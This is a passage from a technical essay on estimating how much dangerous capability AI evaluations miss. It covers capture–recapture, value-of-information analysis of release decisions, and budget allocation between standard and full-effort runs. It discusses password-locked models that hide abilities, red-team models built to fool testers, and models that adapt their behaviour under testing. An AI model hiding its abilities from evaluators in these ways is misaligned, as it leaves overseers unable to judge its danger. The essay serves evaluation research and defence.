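A cheaper option is to have outsiders review the method. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's tests of whether a malicious actor could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, past OpenAI's danger thresholds. METR made 17 recommendations. OpenAI had limited the review to changes that could be made within 14 business days. Such recommendations show where a method could improve, but they don't estimate how much capability the method missed.

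Evaluators can make such an estimate from two separate attempts, using a technique that ecologists call capture–recapture. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, ecologists catch some, mark them and put them back. They then catch a second batch and check what share is marked. Evaluators can apply the same method to tasks.

Suppose team A gets a model to solve 30 tasks, team B gets it to solve 24, and 18 tasks are on both lists. Team B found 18 of A's 30, which suggests that B finds about 60% of what the model can do. If B's 24 tasks are 60% of the total, the total is 40:

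N ≈ (A's finds × B's finds) ÷ overlap = (30 × 24) ÷ 18 = 40

Together the teams found 36 different tasks, so the model can probably do about four more that both missed. Because the numbers are small, this estimate could be too low by chance alone, and the true total could be as high as about 45.

The calculation assumes that B is no more likely to succeed on the tasks A found than on the others. But real teams tend to read the same papers, start from similar scaffolds and set similar token limits, so they tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Suppose the model in the example can really do 60 tasks, but 20 of them require fine-tuning, which neither team tries. The two lists and their overlap could be the same as before, in which case the estimate would still be 40 and the teams would believe they had missed four tasks instead of 24.

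The size of this error can be written down. Let p_A and p_B be the shares of the N possible tasks that each team finds, and let c be the amount by which the share found by both exceeds p_A × p_B, the figure expected if the teams' successes were unrelated. Then:

estimate ≈ N × (p_A × p_B) ÷ (p_A × p_B + c)

In the example, p_A is 50%, p_B is 40% and both teams find 30% of the tasks, so c is 10 percentage points and the estimate is two-thirds of the true value. Whenever c is positive, the estimate is too low and the teams underestimate how much they have missed. c can be positive even when the teams share no methods, because some tasks are harder for everyone to elicit.

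The estimate can also be too high. If the teams deliberately divide the work between them, their lists will overlap little, which inflates the estimate. Lucky guesses or undetected cheating in one team's list have the same effect.

Capture–recapture gives no estimate when both teams find nothing, because the formula becomes zero divided by zero. This is a serious limitation in dangerous-capability tests, where finding no successes is often the result that most needs checking. The teams can apply the method to easier tasks in the same field, but then they have to assume that what they missed on those tasks indicates what they missed on the dangerous ones.

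METR's comparison of its own scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex is a partial substitute for a second team, since other people designed those products. METR (2026) repeatedly resampled its results to see how far chance could explain the differences. Claude Code beat METR's scaffold in 50.7% of the samples and Codex did in 14.5%, so METR had no evidence that its own scaffolds were failing to elicit much of the models' ability. However, the methods were not very independent. METR ran all the tests itself, using versions of the two products that it described as rough around the edges. Claude Code's main agent is also a simple loop, much like the ReAct scaffold METR compared it with, so the two could easily miss the same abilities.

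### Later discovery

After a release, many more people work on a model, often for much longer than the evaluators had. The difference between the best later score and the score at release is a lower bound on how much the original test missed. METR's guidelines recommend comparing later performance with the evaluators' projection.

Records of this kind could help set a safety margin. METR's example evaluation protocol adds a margin for abilities that people might unlock after the test, and in 2024 METR ran an experiment with GPT-4 agents to estimate how large that margin should be. The known cases differ too much to support a single figure. A new scaffold greatly improved GPT-4 Turbo's results on one kind of software vulnerability, while METR's own work on a GPT-4 agent made little difference. METR's later comparison also suggests that the gap is small, at least for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code,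 where raising the token budget from 8 million to 32 million barely changed the estimated time horizon.

Published cases are a biased sample because a team that greatly raises an old model's score is more likely to publish than one that tries for a month and gains nothing. This makes the typical gap between original and improved scores look larger than it is. But the gap for any one model may be understated, since people may still find better methods, particularly if the model is new.

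A later gain can also have causes other than poor elicitation. Solutions to the tasks may have appeared online, where an agent with a browser can find them. Better tools and cheaper tokens may also have increased what the model can do since the test. To rule out these causes, a team can rerun the old model on unpublished tasks, using only the tools and token budgets that people had when it was released. Any gain that remains is one the evaluators could have found. The rerun is possible only if the developer keeps the old model available.

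Later discovery requires little work from the original evaluators, because other people do most of it. Its main drawback is that it comes too late for the release decision. The developer can still restrict access if the model is behind an online service, but if the weights are public, the finding can only improve the next evaluation.

### Do planted abilities resemble natural failures?

The main objection to known-answer tests, which Greenblatt and colleagues raise themselves, is that an ability hidden by training may be easier to recover than one that testers have missed for ordinary reasons. A password lock can be a simple rule, whereas a natural failure may depend on context in complicated ways. Greenblatt and colleagues had also trained the strong ability into the model shortly before hiding it, so it may have been unusually easy to bring back. Taylor and colleagues warn that their success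 with training may not carry over to models that hide abilities for other reasons.

Greenblatt and colleagues tested part of the objection on a toy task, in which small models applied simple functions to numbers. They added the lock to some models after normal training and built it into others from the start. The second group needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock, but still only a small number. Adding the lock after training therefore made recovery look easier than it was, though not by enough to overturn the main result. These models had only 18 million parameters, so the effect in a frontier model could be quite different.

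Known-answer tests are useful even if planted abilities are easier to find. A method that fails on an easy case, as steering did in *The Elicitation Game*, deserves little trust on a hard one. Success is weaker evidence, because a recovery rate measured on easier cases should be read as an upper limit on d.

Planted abilities are not always easier to find than natural ones, though. Taylor and colleagues note that models designed to fool testers, as their red team's were, may be harder to detect than ones that arise by accident. Prompting did badly against these models, but it may work well against a natural failure caused by an unclear instruction. A model that adapts its behaviour to the test could be even harder to detect.

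Password-locked models also leave out some of the most common reasons for a low score. They test whether a method can find abilities that the right prompt would reveal, but not what the model could do with better tools or a better scaffold. They don't show whether a run had enough tokens either, although the slope of the score at the budget cap gives some evidence about that.

An evaluator can include these doubts in the estimate of d. Suppose there is a 70% chance that natural failures are like the planted ones. If they are, the evaluator estimates d at 95% from known-answer tests. If they aren't, the evaluator guesses 40%. The overall estimate is 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 40%, or 78.5%. Even unlimited perfect results on planted abilities could raise it only to 82%. At that point, it makes more sense to spend money finding out whether the two kinds of failure are alike.

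One way is to test the method on natural failures. Greenblatt and colleagues used planted abilities partly because they knew of only a few natural failures, but more have been discovered since. Organisers could take an older model from which people eventually drew much more than the first evaluators did, and give it to a new team with the tools of the time. The team would need to be people who had not heard what the model turned out to be able to do. Their recoveries would go into the same Beta formula.

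## What is a test worth before a release decision?

Knowing how often an elicitation method recovers hidden abilities helps a developer only if it can change what the developer does with a model. Value-of-information analysis measures this benefit by comparing the loss a decision-maker should expect with and without the information. Developers can therefore use it to compare another round of model testing with a check on the elicitation method, even though the two produce different kinds of results.

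Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer popularised value of information analysis in the 1960s as part of Bayesian decision theory, and Ronald Howard developed it further that decade. Health economists later adopted it to decide which medical research is worth funding. *Value of Information Analysis for Research Decisions* (Fenwick, Steuten and colleagues, 2020) traces its formal use in setting health research priorities to papers by Claxton in 1999 and Meltzer in 2001, but says that few real decisions rely on it. In AI safety, *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) treats dangerous-capability testing as a source of information for policy and models how well it detects different levels of danger.

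### Actions, states, losses and a prior

The analysis starts with a list of possible actions, such as releasing a model as it is or adding safeguards first, and the possible states of the world (the model has the capability or lacks it). It also needs a loss for each combination of action and state, and a prior, which is the probability of each state before any new evidence. *Scalable Decisions using a Bayesian Decision-Theoretic Approach* (Ng and Imbens, 2026) describes a system of this kind at Amazon. The system compares the expected losses from launching a supply chain change and from rolling it back, and recommends the action with the smaller expected loss.

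Write L(a, ω) for the loss from action a in state ω, and E for an average weighted by probability. With no further evidence, the best available expected loss is:

L₀ = minₐ E[L(a, ω)]

The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the reduction in expected loss from learning the true state before acting:

EVPI = L₀ − E[minₐ L(a, ω)]

The two terms differ only in the order of choosing and averaging. In L₀, the decision-maker picks one action before seeing the state, and its results are averaged over the states, whereas in the second term they see the state and pick the best action for it before the averaging.

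The expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI) applies when the decision-maker learns one unknown, φ, and remains uncertain about the rest:

EVPPI(φ) = L₀ − E[minₐ E[L(a, ω) | φ]]

Real studies seldom settle anything completely. The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is the value of a particular study that will produce data x:

EVSI(x) = L₀ − E[minₐ E[L(a, ω) | x]]

Rothery, Strong and colleagues (2020), in *Value of Information Analytical Methods*, give the same definitions in terms of benefits to maximise. *The Last Expectation* (2026) uses costs to minimise, which suits a decision about harm. The expected net benefit of sampling is a study's EVSI minus its cost, and the best study design is the one with the highest net benefit. The EVPPI of an unknown is an upper limit on the EVSI of any study that informs only that unknown. For example, if perfect knowledge of an unknown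 would be worth $1 million, a study that informs only that unknown is not worth $2 million.

### A release decision with an uncertain test

The following figures are illustrative. A developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model has a dangerous capability. Releasing a model with the capability and no extra safeguards causes a loss of 100. Safeguards prevent all of that loss but cause a loss of 10 whether or not the model has the capability. A testing campaign's detection rate, d, is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.3, and the campaign produces no false positives.

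**Without a test**, the developer expects a loss of 0.2 × 100 = 20 from releasing the model as it is and a loss of 10 from releasing it with safeguards, so it adds the safeguards.

**One campaign, d unknown.** The average detection rate is 0.6.

- The campaign reveals the capability with probability 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. The developer then adds safeguards, at a cost of 10.
- The model is capable but the campaign misses it with probability 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08.
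- The campaign finds nothing with probability 0.8 + 0.08 = 0.88. The chance that the model is capable is then 0.08 ÷ 0.88, or 9.1%, so release has an expected loss of 9.1. Safeguards would cost 10, so the developer releases.

The expected loss is 0.12 × 10 + 0.08 × 100 = 9.2.

**One campaign, d known.** Suppose the developer learns d before deciding on release.

- If d is 0.9, the campaign reveals the capability with probability 0.18 and misses it with probability 0.02. Releasing after a failed campaign gives an expected loss of 0.18 × 10 + 0.02 × 100 = 3.8.
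- If d is 0.3, the chance that a model is capable after a failed campaign is 0.14 ÷ 0.94, or 14.9%. Release would have an expected loss of 14.9, so the developer adds safeguards whatever the campaign finds, and the loss is 10.

The average is (3.8 + 10) ÷ 2 = 6.9.

**Two campaigns, d unknown.** Suppose the campaigns are independent given d, so the second has probability d of finding a capability that the first missed. If the model is capable, both campaigns miss the capability with probability 0.1² = 0.01 if d is 0.9, and 0.7² = 0.49 if d is 0.3. The average is 0.25. The developer catches the capability with probability 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15 and misses it with probability 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. After two failures, the chance that the model is capable is 0.05 ÷ 0.85, or 5.9%, and the developer releases. The expected loss is 0.15 × 10 + 0.05 × 100 = 6.5.

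With two campaigns and d known to be 0.9, the expected loss is 0.198 × 10 + 0.002 × 100 = 2.18. If d is known to be 0.3, the chance that the model is capable after two failures is 0.098 ÷ 0.898, or 10.9%, so safeguards, with a loss of 10, are still slightly better than release. The average of the two losses is 6.09.

The same steps for three campaigns give the last row of this table.

| Campaigns | Expected loss, d unknown | Expected loss, d known | Value of learning d |
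|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 9.2 | 6.9 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 6.5 | 6.09 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 0 |

If the harm of 100 stands for $100 million, learning d after one campaign is worth up to $2.3 million, and the campaign by itself is worth $0.8 million.

With two campaigns, using the average detection rate understates the chance that both miss a capable model. A rate of 0.6 for each gives 0.4² = 0.16, but the correct figure is 0.25. It is higher because both campaigns share the same unknown d, so if the first misses a capable model, both probably used the weaker method. On average, the second campaign catches only 37.5% of the capable models that the first one missed.

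### Reliability is worth nothing without a test

Learning d has no value when there is no campaign to interpret. The developer adds safeguards whether d is 0.9 or 0.3, because neither figure provides any information about the model.

Analysts often set research priorities by computing the EVPPI of each unknown separately, which would therefore be misleading here. The EVPPI of the capability would be 8, since a developer who knew the truth would add safeguards only to capable models and expect a loss of 0.2 × 10 = 2. The EVPPI of d would be zero, so the analyst would never fund a known-answer test. Fenwick and colleagues warn that the values of separate unknowns usually don't sum to the value of learning them together, and recommend calculating EVPPI for groups of unknowns that a study would inform together. In a release decision, the analyst should value a check on the method together with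 the campaign it will help to interpret.

Leaving d out of the analysis is worse. Fenwick and colleagues point out that omitting an unknown for lack of evidence amounts to assuming its value is certain. A developer who treats a failed campaign as proof of safety has assumed d is 1. If d is really 0.3, this developer releases after every failed campaign and has an expected loss of 0.06 × 10 + 0.14 × 100 = 14.6, compared with 10 if it had run no test and added safeguards. A weak test can therefore do harm on average if the developer trusts it too much, though not if the developer interprets it correctly.

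### From complements to substitutes

Learning d becomes valuable once the developer plans a campaign, but its value falls as more campaigns follow. Economists call two pieces of information complements if each makes the other more valuable, and substitutes if each makes the other less valuable. Learning d and the first campaign are complements, because knowing d raises the campaign's value from 0.8 to 3.1. Learning d and the second campaign are substitutes, because knowing d lowers the second campaign's value from 2.7 to 0.81.

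*All Substitution Is Local* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) explains when one source of information raises or reduces the value of another. It considers decisions with a limited number of actions and groups the decision-maker's possible beliefs into regions by which action is best. A source that can never move the decision-maker into a different region has no value by itself, but it may raise the value of another source. Only a source that sometimes changes the decision by itself can reduce another's value.

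In one of Shah and colleagues' numerical examples, a source that could not change the decision raised the value of another source by a quarter. In a second, both sources helped to choose between the same two actions, and consulting one cut the value of the other from 2.5 to about 0.09. Two sources that can each change the decision can still raise each other's value if they bear on different choices. The paper leaves open exactly when one source raises or lowers the value of another.

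The release example fits their account. Before any campaign, the developer would keep the safeguards whatever the value of d, so learning d is worth nothing. After one failed campaign, the developer plans to release, but would change that decision if either a second campaign succeeded or d turned out to be 0.3. After three failures, the chance that the model is capable is below 10% even if d is 0.3, so the developer would release either way and learning d is again worth nothing.

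### A second campaign or a check on the first

Suppose the developer plans one campaign and can afford either a second campaign or learning d. A second campaign reduces the expected loss to 6.5, and learning d reduces it to 6.9. If the two cost the same, the second campaign is slightly better, but only if it is an independent attempt to elicit the capability. A team that reuses the first team's scaffold and prompts may repeat its failures.

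Let ρ be the probability that the second campaign merely repeats the first one's failures. Together they then miss a capable model with probability 0.4ρ + 0.25(1 − ρ), and the expected loss is:

6.5 + 2.7ρ

This equals 6.9 when ρ is about 0.15. If the second campaign has more than about a 15% chance of repeating the first one's failures, learning d is the better use of the budget. The chance could easily be higher than that if the two teams use similar methods.

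The comparison is biased toward the check because it assumes that the developer learns d exactly, while known-answer tests provide only a sample. The next table gives the value of such tests to a developer who will also run one campaign, assuming that the method recovers a planted ability as often as it would a real one. If a second campaign is more likely to repeat the first one's failures than the figure in the last column, the known-answer tests are the better purchase at equal cost.

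| Known-answer tests | Value | Break-even ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 52% |
| 5 | 2.0 | 27% |
| 10 | 2.2 | 17% |
| Unlimited | 2.3 | 15% |

The gains from additional tests diminish quickly. If the single test in the first row succeeds, the average estimate of d rises from 0.6 to 0.75, and if it fails, the estimate drops to 0.375. After a failed campaign, the developer releases if the test succeeded and adds safeguards if it failed, so even one trial can change the decision. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (2025) shows the same pattern in an engineering problem, where the value of a sample approaches the value of knowing the quantity exactly as the sample grows.

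A check on the method can also inform more than one release decision. In health economics, analysts multiply the value of information for one patient by the number of patients it will help. In an example from Fenwick and colleagues, perfect information is worth two units of health per patient. With 100 patients a year for five years, the total is 943 units after discounting, equivalent to about $47 million. A second campaign on a model mainly informs the decision about that model. Knowledge of d might inform the next three releases, which would make it worth up to 6.9 before discounting if each decision resembled the example.

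That argument is weaker if the method works less well on each new generation of models, as AISI's results on larger token budgets suggest it might. Fenwick and colleagues say that such estimates can depend heavily on how long we assume the information will stay useful. A developer who expects d to change with every model should count the benefit only once.

The order of the purchases also matters. If the campaign succeeds, the developer adds safeguards and no longer needs d, so waiting for the result before paying for the check would save the cost of the check in 12% of cases. But time before a release is short, so running known-answer tests on older models in advance may be worth the small chance of wasting the money.

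### When no answer would change the decision

The value of learning d depends heavily on the size of the harm. If releasing a capable model causes a harm of 40 instead of 100, the developer would release even without a test, because the expected loss of 0.2 × 40 = 8 is less than the 10 that safeguards cost. After a failed campaign with a detection rate of only 0.3, the expected loss from release is 14.9% × 40, or about 6, so the developer still releases. Learning d is then worth nothing, because neither answer changes the decision.

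| Harm from releasing a capable model | Value of one campaign, d unknown | Further value of learning d |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3.6 | 0 |
| 80 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| 110 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 200 | 0 | 2.1 |
| 500 | 0 | 0 |

Learning the detection rate d has value only when the harm is between about 67 and 410. Below that range, the developer releases after a failed campaign even if the method is poor. Above it, the developer adds safeguards even if the method is good, because one failed campaign with a detection rate of 0.9 still leaves a 2.4% chance that the model is capable.

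With a harm of 200, neither the campaign nor knowledge of d has any value alone, but together they are worth 2.1. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) describes the purest case, in which two people each see one random bit and must work out whether the bits differ. Seeing one bit doesn't help anyone guess the answer, which can be worked out only from both. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) shows that the same two signals can be substitutes in one decision and complements in another, depending on what the decision-maker stands to gain. An evaluator therefore can't say whether checking a method is worthwhile without knowing which decision the result will inform.

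The table also shows that the same check can be worth different amounts to a developer and to the public. Suppose a release would cause total harm of 100, of which the developer would bear only 40 and other people the rest. The developer has no reason to learn d, but learning it would be worth 2.3 to an evaluator acting for the public if the public body also controlled the release decision. If the developer keeps control and ignores harm to others, learning d won't change the decision.

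A single formula shows when one campaign can justify release. Let p be the prior probability that the model is capable, H the harm and K the cost of safeguards. After a failed campaign, release is better than safeguards if:

d > (pH − K) ÷ (p(H − K))

In the original example, the break-even detection rate is (20 − 10) ÷ (0.2 × 90), or 56%. The developer's average estimate of 60% is barely above that, which is why finding out whether d is 90% or 30% is worth so much. When H is 40, the break-even rate is negative, so any detection rate is high enough.

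### If the prior and the losses are guesses

The 20% chance of a dangerous capability is a guess, and so is the assumption that the harm would be ten times the cost of safeguards. A critic could reasonably object that the calculation makes the value of a test look more precise than it is.

Past cases can sometimes improve the guesses. Ng and Imbens build their prior from the results of earlier experiments at Amazon. When they assumed that all past changes had the same true effect, the prior pulled new estimates much too strongly towards the average. Allowing the effects to differ gave more reasonable results. Developers could use test records from earlier models in the same way, but they have far fewer models than Amazon has experiments, and a new model may be the first to have a given capability.

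A developer can also repeat the calculation with different guesses to see whether the preferred purchase changes. This table varies only the prior, keeping the harm at 100 and assuming the developer will run at least one campaign.

| Prior chance that the model is capable | Value of a second campaign | Value of learning d |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.35 | 0 |
| 15% | 2.03 | 0.48 |
| 20% | 2.70 | 2.30 |
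| 25% | 1.88 | 2.63 |
| 30% | 0.25 | 2.15 |
| 40% | 0 | 1.20 |

The ranking reverses at a prior of about 22%, close to the original guess of 20%. A developer can hardly know the prior that accurately, so the second campaign's small advantage at 20% shouldn't determine how the money is spent. The choice is clearer at the ends of the table. The money is better spent on more testing if the capability is unlikely, and on finding out how good the test is if the capability is fairly likely.

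The value of testing the method also depends on what the developer already believes about it. If the developer is already 90% sure that d is 0.9, learning d for certain is worth only 0.46, because the result probably won't change the developer's plan.

*Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar, 2026) formalizes this approach for cases where the evidence supports a set of priors but can't single out one. The analyst calculates the value of information under every prior in the set and compares the range with the cost of the research. The research is worthwhile whichever prior is right if the lowest value exceeds the cost, and isn't worthwhile under any of them if the highest value is below it. Otherwise the conclusion depends on the choice of prior, and the analyst should say so.

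If the developer can defend any prior between 18% and 35%, learning d after one campaign is worth between 1.57 and 2.93. A check that costs 1 is worth buying at every prior in that range, one that costs 2 at only some of them, and one that costs 3 at none. The value is highest at a prior of about 22%, so a developer who tried only the two extremes would get 1.57 and 1.68 and miss the maximum of 2.93. Iskandar reports the same problem in a health example, where the highest value among the original probability distributions was £349 but a mixture of them gave £514.

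The expected-loss formulas also assume a risk-neutral decision-maker, but a government might judge each action by its worst expected result across all plausible priors. Information can then be worth more than it would be under any single prior. In Iskandar's example, each of two actions gains 1 in one state and loses 1 in the other. Under any single prior, perfect information is worth at most 1. Someone who assumes the worst prior for each action expects to lose 1 without information and gain 1 with it, so the information is worth 2 to them. Iskandar recommends choosing the decision rule before seeing the results, because different rules suit different questions.

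Sensitivity analysis can't correct a calculation that leaves out an important possibility. The release example assumes that safeguards work perfectly and that every success is genuine. If cheating can produce a false success, some harmless models will get safeguards they don't need, and if safeguards sometimes fail, a model can cause harm even when testing has found its dangerous capability. Rothery and colleagues advise analysts to include uncertainty about the structure of a decision model where they can, for example by comparing several versions of it, because ignoring that uncertainty amounts to assuming that the model is perfect.

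### Why a little information can be worth nothing

The first small amount of testing can be less valuable than the testing that follows, unlike most purchases, which have diminishing returns. *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information* explains that in 1984 Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz found conditions under which the marginal value of a small amount of information is zero. Free information can't make a decision-maker worse off on average, so unless the information is useless altogether, its value must grow at an increasing rate over some range.

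The release example shows this clearly when the developer knows d and runs one campaign.

| Detection rate | Value of the campaign |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0 |
| 30% | 0 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.8 |
| 70% | 2.6 |
| 90% | 6.2 |
| 100% | 8.0 |

If d is below the break-even rate of 56%, a failed campaign is too weak as evidence to justify release, and a successful one only confirms the developer's plan to add safeguards. Raising d from zero to 50% therefore has no value for this decision unless further work takes it past 56%. Above 56%, each additional ten percentage points adds 1.8 to the test's value.

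The flat part exists because the developer has only two actions. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) notes that evaluation results feed into decisions that require clear-cut choices, so release decisions often have this form. If the developer could adjust the safeguards gradually, weak evidence would justify a small adjustment. Even then, weak evidence might be worth very little, because a small change in safeguards near the best setting barely changes the loss, so halving an already weak signal typically cuts its value to about a quarter.

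The theorem has exceptions. The original result assumes a finite number of states and possible signals, and *Another look at the Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* (Chade and Schlee, 2002) sets out conditions for a more general version. The result also depends on how small amounts of information are measured. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) finds that one natural measure gives diminishing returns everywhere, while another almost never does.

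A harm of 40 is an exception in the release example, because the developer then plans to release and a single success is conclusive evidence that would change the plan. The value of a campaign is 6d, so each percentage point of detection rate adds 0.06, starting with the first. A test that rarely succeeds can therefore be useful to a developer who would otherwise release, even if it is useless to one who would otherwise add safeguards.

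Small checks on the method can also be worth nothing. In the earlier example, the developer is 90% sure that d is 0.9. After one failed known-answer test, the average estimate of d is still 64%, which is above the break-even rate. The developer still releases if the campaign finds nothing, so one test is worth zero. Two failed tests would lower the estimate to 39% and change the decision, so a pair of tests is worth about 0.17.

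An evaluator who considered these tests one at a time would never run the first. *HB-PVI* (2026) used such a one-step rule to decide whether an activity-recognition system should collect labelled examples from each of 47 people. Under the main settings, the value of the next example was zero in all 470 decisions, so the system collected nothing. This may have been the right choice, but looking only one step ahead can't rule out that a larger batch would have been useful. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026) simulated a system that decides how many outputs to audit. The results depended strongly on the prior, and without any initial feedback the system could stop collecting information.

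To avoid this trap, an evaluator can calculate the value of complete plans, such as no testing, one campaign with ten known-answer tests, or three campaigns. With a harm of 200 and d unknown, the first two campaigns are worth nothing, because the developer adds safeguards whatever the results. If all three fail, release becomes the better choice, so the three campaigns together are worth 1.46. One campaign with d known is worth 2.1, so if the two plans cost the same, the developer should run one campaign and spend the rest of the budget on finding out how much to trust it.

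## How should a budget be split to estimate a score precisely?

To value a test by its effect on a release decision, developers need a prior and a set of losses, and they mostly have to guess both. An evaluator who just wants a precise score needs only to know how much each kind of measurement varies and what it costs. A small pilot study can provide rough figures for both.

### The square-root rule

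Suppose an estimate combines n cheap measurements, which cost c₁ each, with m expensive ones, which cost c₂ each. Its variance often has the form

variance = a/n + b/m

where a and b describe how much single measurements of each kind vary. The evaluator wants the lowest variance for a total cost of c₁n + c₂m.

One more cheap measurement lowers the variance by about a/n², so a dollar spent on cheap measurements lowers it by a/(c₁n²). A dollar spent on expensive ones lowers it by b/(c₂m²). While these two figures differ, the evaluator can gain by moving money towards the larger. The best split makes them equal, which gives

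n/m = √(a·c₂ / b·c₁)

Because of the square root, the best split changes slowly as costs change. If the cost of each expensive measurement quadruples, the evaluator should only double the number of cheap measurements per expensive one.

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) applies this rule to answers graded by a language model. The judge model scores every answer cheaply, and a trusted grader labels a small random sample. Evaluators use the labelled answers to fit a curve that converts judge scores into expected labels, a step called calibration, and then apply the curve to all the scores. With few labels the curve is uncertain, and more judge scores can't reduce that uncertainty. In the formula, a/n is the noise from the choice of answers and b/m is the noise from calibration.

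Intervals that ignore the calibration noise can miss the true value far more often than they should. When Landesberg and Narayan treated raw judge scores as trusted labels, none of the nominal 95% intervals in 50 repetitions contained the true value.

An evaluator can also use the rule to check an existing split. At the best split, each kind of measurement's share of the variance equals its share of the spending. If calibration accounts for a larger share of the variance than of the spending, the evaluator should buy more labels. If it accounts for a smaller share, they should buy more cheap scores.

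The paper works through a case with 1,000 cheap scores and 50 labels. A label costs about 16 times as much as a score, so the total cost is 1,000 + 800 = 1,800 units, and labels take 44% of it. Calibration causes about 90% of the variance, so the split has far too few labels. If the current variance is set to 1, then a/1,000 is 0.1 and b/50 is 0.9, so a = 100 and b = 45. The best ratio of labels to scores is therefore √(45 ÷ (100 × 16)), or about 17%, compared with the current 5%.

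Landesberg and Narayan stop at the ratio. For the same 1,800 units, it works out at about 489 scores and 82 labels:

| | Cheap scores | Labels | Labels' share of spending | Calibration's share of variance | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original split | 1,000 | 50 | 44% | 90% | 1.00 |
| Best split | 489 | 82 | 73% | 73% | 0.75 |

Halving the number of cheap scores and buying 32 more labels cuts the variance by a quarter. The confidence interval becomes about 13% narrower, because its width depends on the square root of the variance. Landesberg and Narayan had kept the labels at 5% to save money, since that was enough to rank the systems well. An evaluator comparing two models can often accept a less precise score than one deciding whether a model is above a threshold.

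A split that is only roughly right costs little. If s is the share of the budget spent on expensive measurements and s* is the best share, then

variance ÷ lowest possible variance = 1 + (s − s*)² ÷ (s(1 − s))

If the best share is 50%, spending 60% instead raises the variance by 4%, spending 80% raises it by 56%, and spending 90% nearly triples it. Rough values of a and b are therefore enough, as long as the evaluator avoids extreme splits.

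### Standard runs on every task, full effort on some

For elicitation, the cheap measurement is a standard run: one attempt with the default scaffold and a moderate token budget. The expensive measurement is a full-effort run, with the best scaffold, many more tokens and perhaps fine-tuning. The evaluator gives n tasks a standard run, draws m of them at random for full effort, and calculates

estimate = average standard score on the n tasks + average gain from full effort on the m tasks

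This has the same form as prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that corrects many cheap predictions with a few accurate measurements. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic method and extends it to several kinds of prediction. In its examples, too, the cheap measurement is an automatic grader's score, so applying the method to elicitation is an analogy that the paper doesn't test.

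When the m tasks are a random subset of the n, b is the variance of the gain across tasks. The other constant, a, is the variance of the full-effort score minus b. Standard runs are therefore most useful when the gain is nearly the same on every task, because a few full-effort runs are then enough to measure it.

Suppose a model solves 30% of tasks with a standard run and 45% with full effort, and that full effort never loses a task that the standard run solved. The gain is 1 on 15% of tasks and 0 on the rest, so its variance, b, is 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275. The full-effort score has a variance of 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475, so a is 0.2475 − 0.1275 = 0.12. If full effort costs 20 times as much as a standard run, the best ratio of n to m is √(0.12 × 20 ÷ 0.1275), or about 4.3. The following table compares ways to spend a budget worth 2,000 standard runs.

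| Tasks with a standard run | Tasks with full effort | Standard error (points) | Bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0 | 1.0 | −15 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 5.2 | 0 |
| 357 | 82 | 4.3 | 0 |
| 0 | 100 | 5.0 | 0 |

The first plan has the smallest standard error but misses the whole 15-point gain. Among the unbiased plans, the best split lowers the standard error by less than a point compared with full-effort runs alone, and an even split of the money does slightly worse than full-effort runs alone. Standard runs help more when they predict the full-effort result well or cost much less than full-effort runs.

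Runs under the standard protocol don't help at all if the model fails every task in them. In that case the gain equals the full-effort score, a is zero, and the evaluator should put the whole budget into full-effort runs. Evaluators often face this situation when testing for dangerous capabilities.

An evaluator may have more than two levels of effort available. Cowen-Breen and colleagues describe a cascade in which a cheap measurement helps to estimate a better one, which in turn helps to estimate the best. For example, an evaluator could run the default scaffold on every task, a long run on a subset and a fine-tuned model on a still smaller subset. If each level uses its own random sample, the number of tasks at each level should be proportional to √(variance ÷ cost), where "variance" means the variance of the gain over the level below. In the grading experiments, their method relied mainly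 on the cheaper graders when the budget was small and used the more expensive ones as the budget grew.

### What the translation assumes

The evaluator has to pick the full-effort tasks at random. If a team concentrates on tasks where the model nearly succeeded, as it naturally wants to, the average gain there would overstate the gain on the rest. Working first on the tasks that matter most to a decision also produces a poor estimate of the average, though it is a sensible way to find a dangerous ability.

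The protocol must also stay the same throughout. Human graders can label the fiftieth answer by the same rules as the first, but engineers learn as they work and may have a better scaffold by the fiftieth task. The early and later tasks then measure different protocols. METR avoids this problem by developing the protocol on separate tasks before the final test.

Developing the protocol also has a fixed cost, which the formula leaves out. If engineers' time takes 500 of the 2,000 units in the example, the best ratio of n to m stays the same, but the standard error rises from 4.3 to 5.0 points. If the remaining 1,500 units were instead spent on full effort for every task, they would cover 75 tasks and give a standard error of 5.7 points.

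The most important assumption is that full-effort performance equals reachable capability, θ*. Landesberg and Narayan make an equivalent assumption, that their trusted labels agree on average with what an ideal grader would say, and leave it to people with knowledge of the subject to judge whether this is true. If the best scaffold the team could build scores ten points below θ*, the estimate will be ten points too low for any n and m. The method measures only the gap between two protocols, so the evaluator has to use known-answer tests or outside teams to investigate any gap between full-effort performance and θ*.

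Finally, reusing the gain measured on one model for another requires evidence that it carries over. In the grading case, if one set of labels serves k systems, the best ratio of labels to scores per system rises by a factor of √k, because the cost of calibration is spread over all of them. By the same arithmetic, it would be worth spending more on a study of the elicitation gap if several models could share the result. But Landesberg and Narayan recommend checking the calibration on each new system with about 50 to 200 labels, and some of the systems they tested failed this check. In a coding test, the calibrated judge overestimated the pass rate of a deliberately unhelpful system by 28 percentage points. It also overestimated one ordinary system by 6.5 points, apparently because the judge and the system were the same model. AISI found that newer models gain more from large token budgets,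 which suggests that elicitation gaps would often fail such a check.

### Tasks, prompts, scaffolds and judges together

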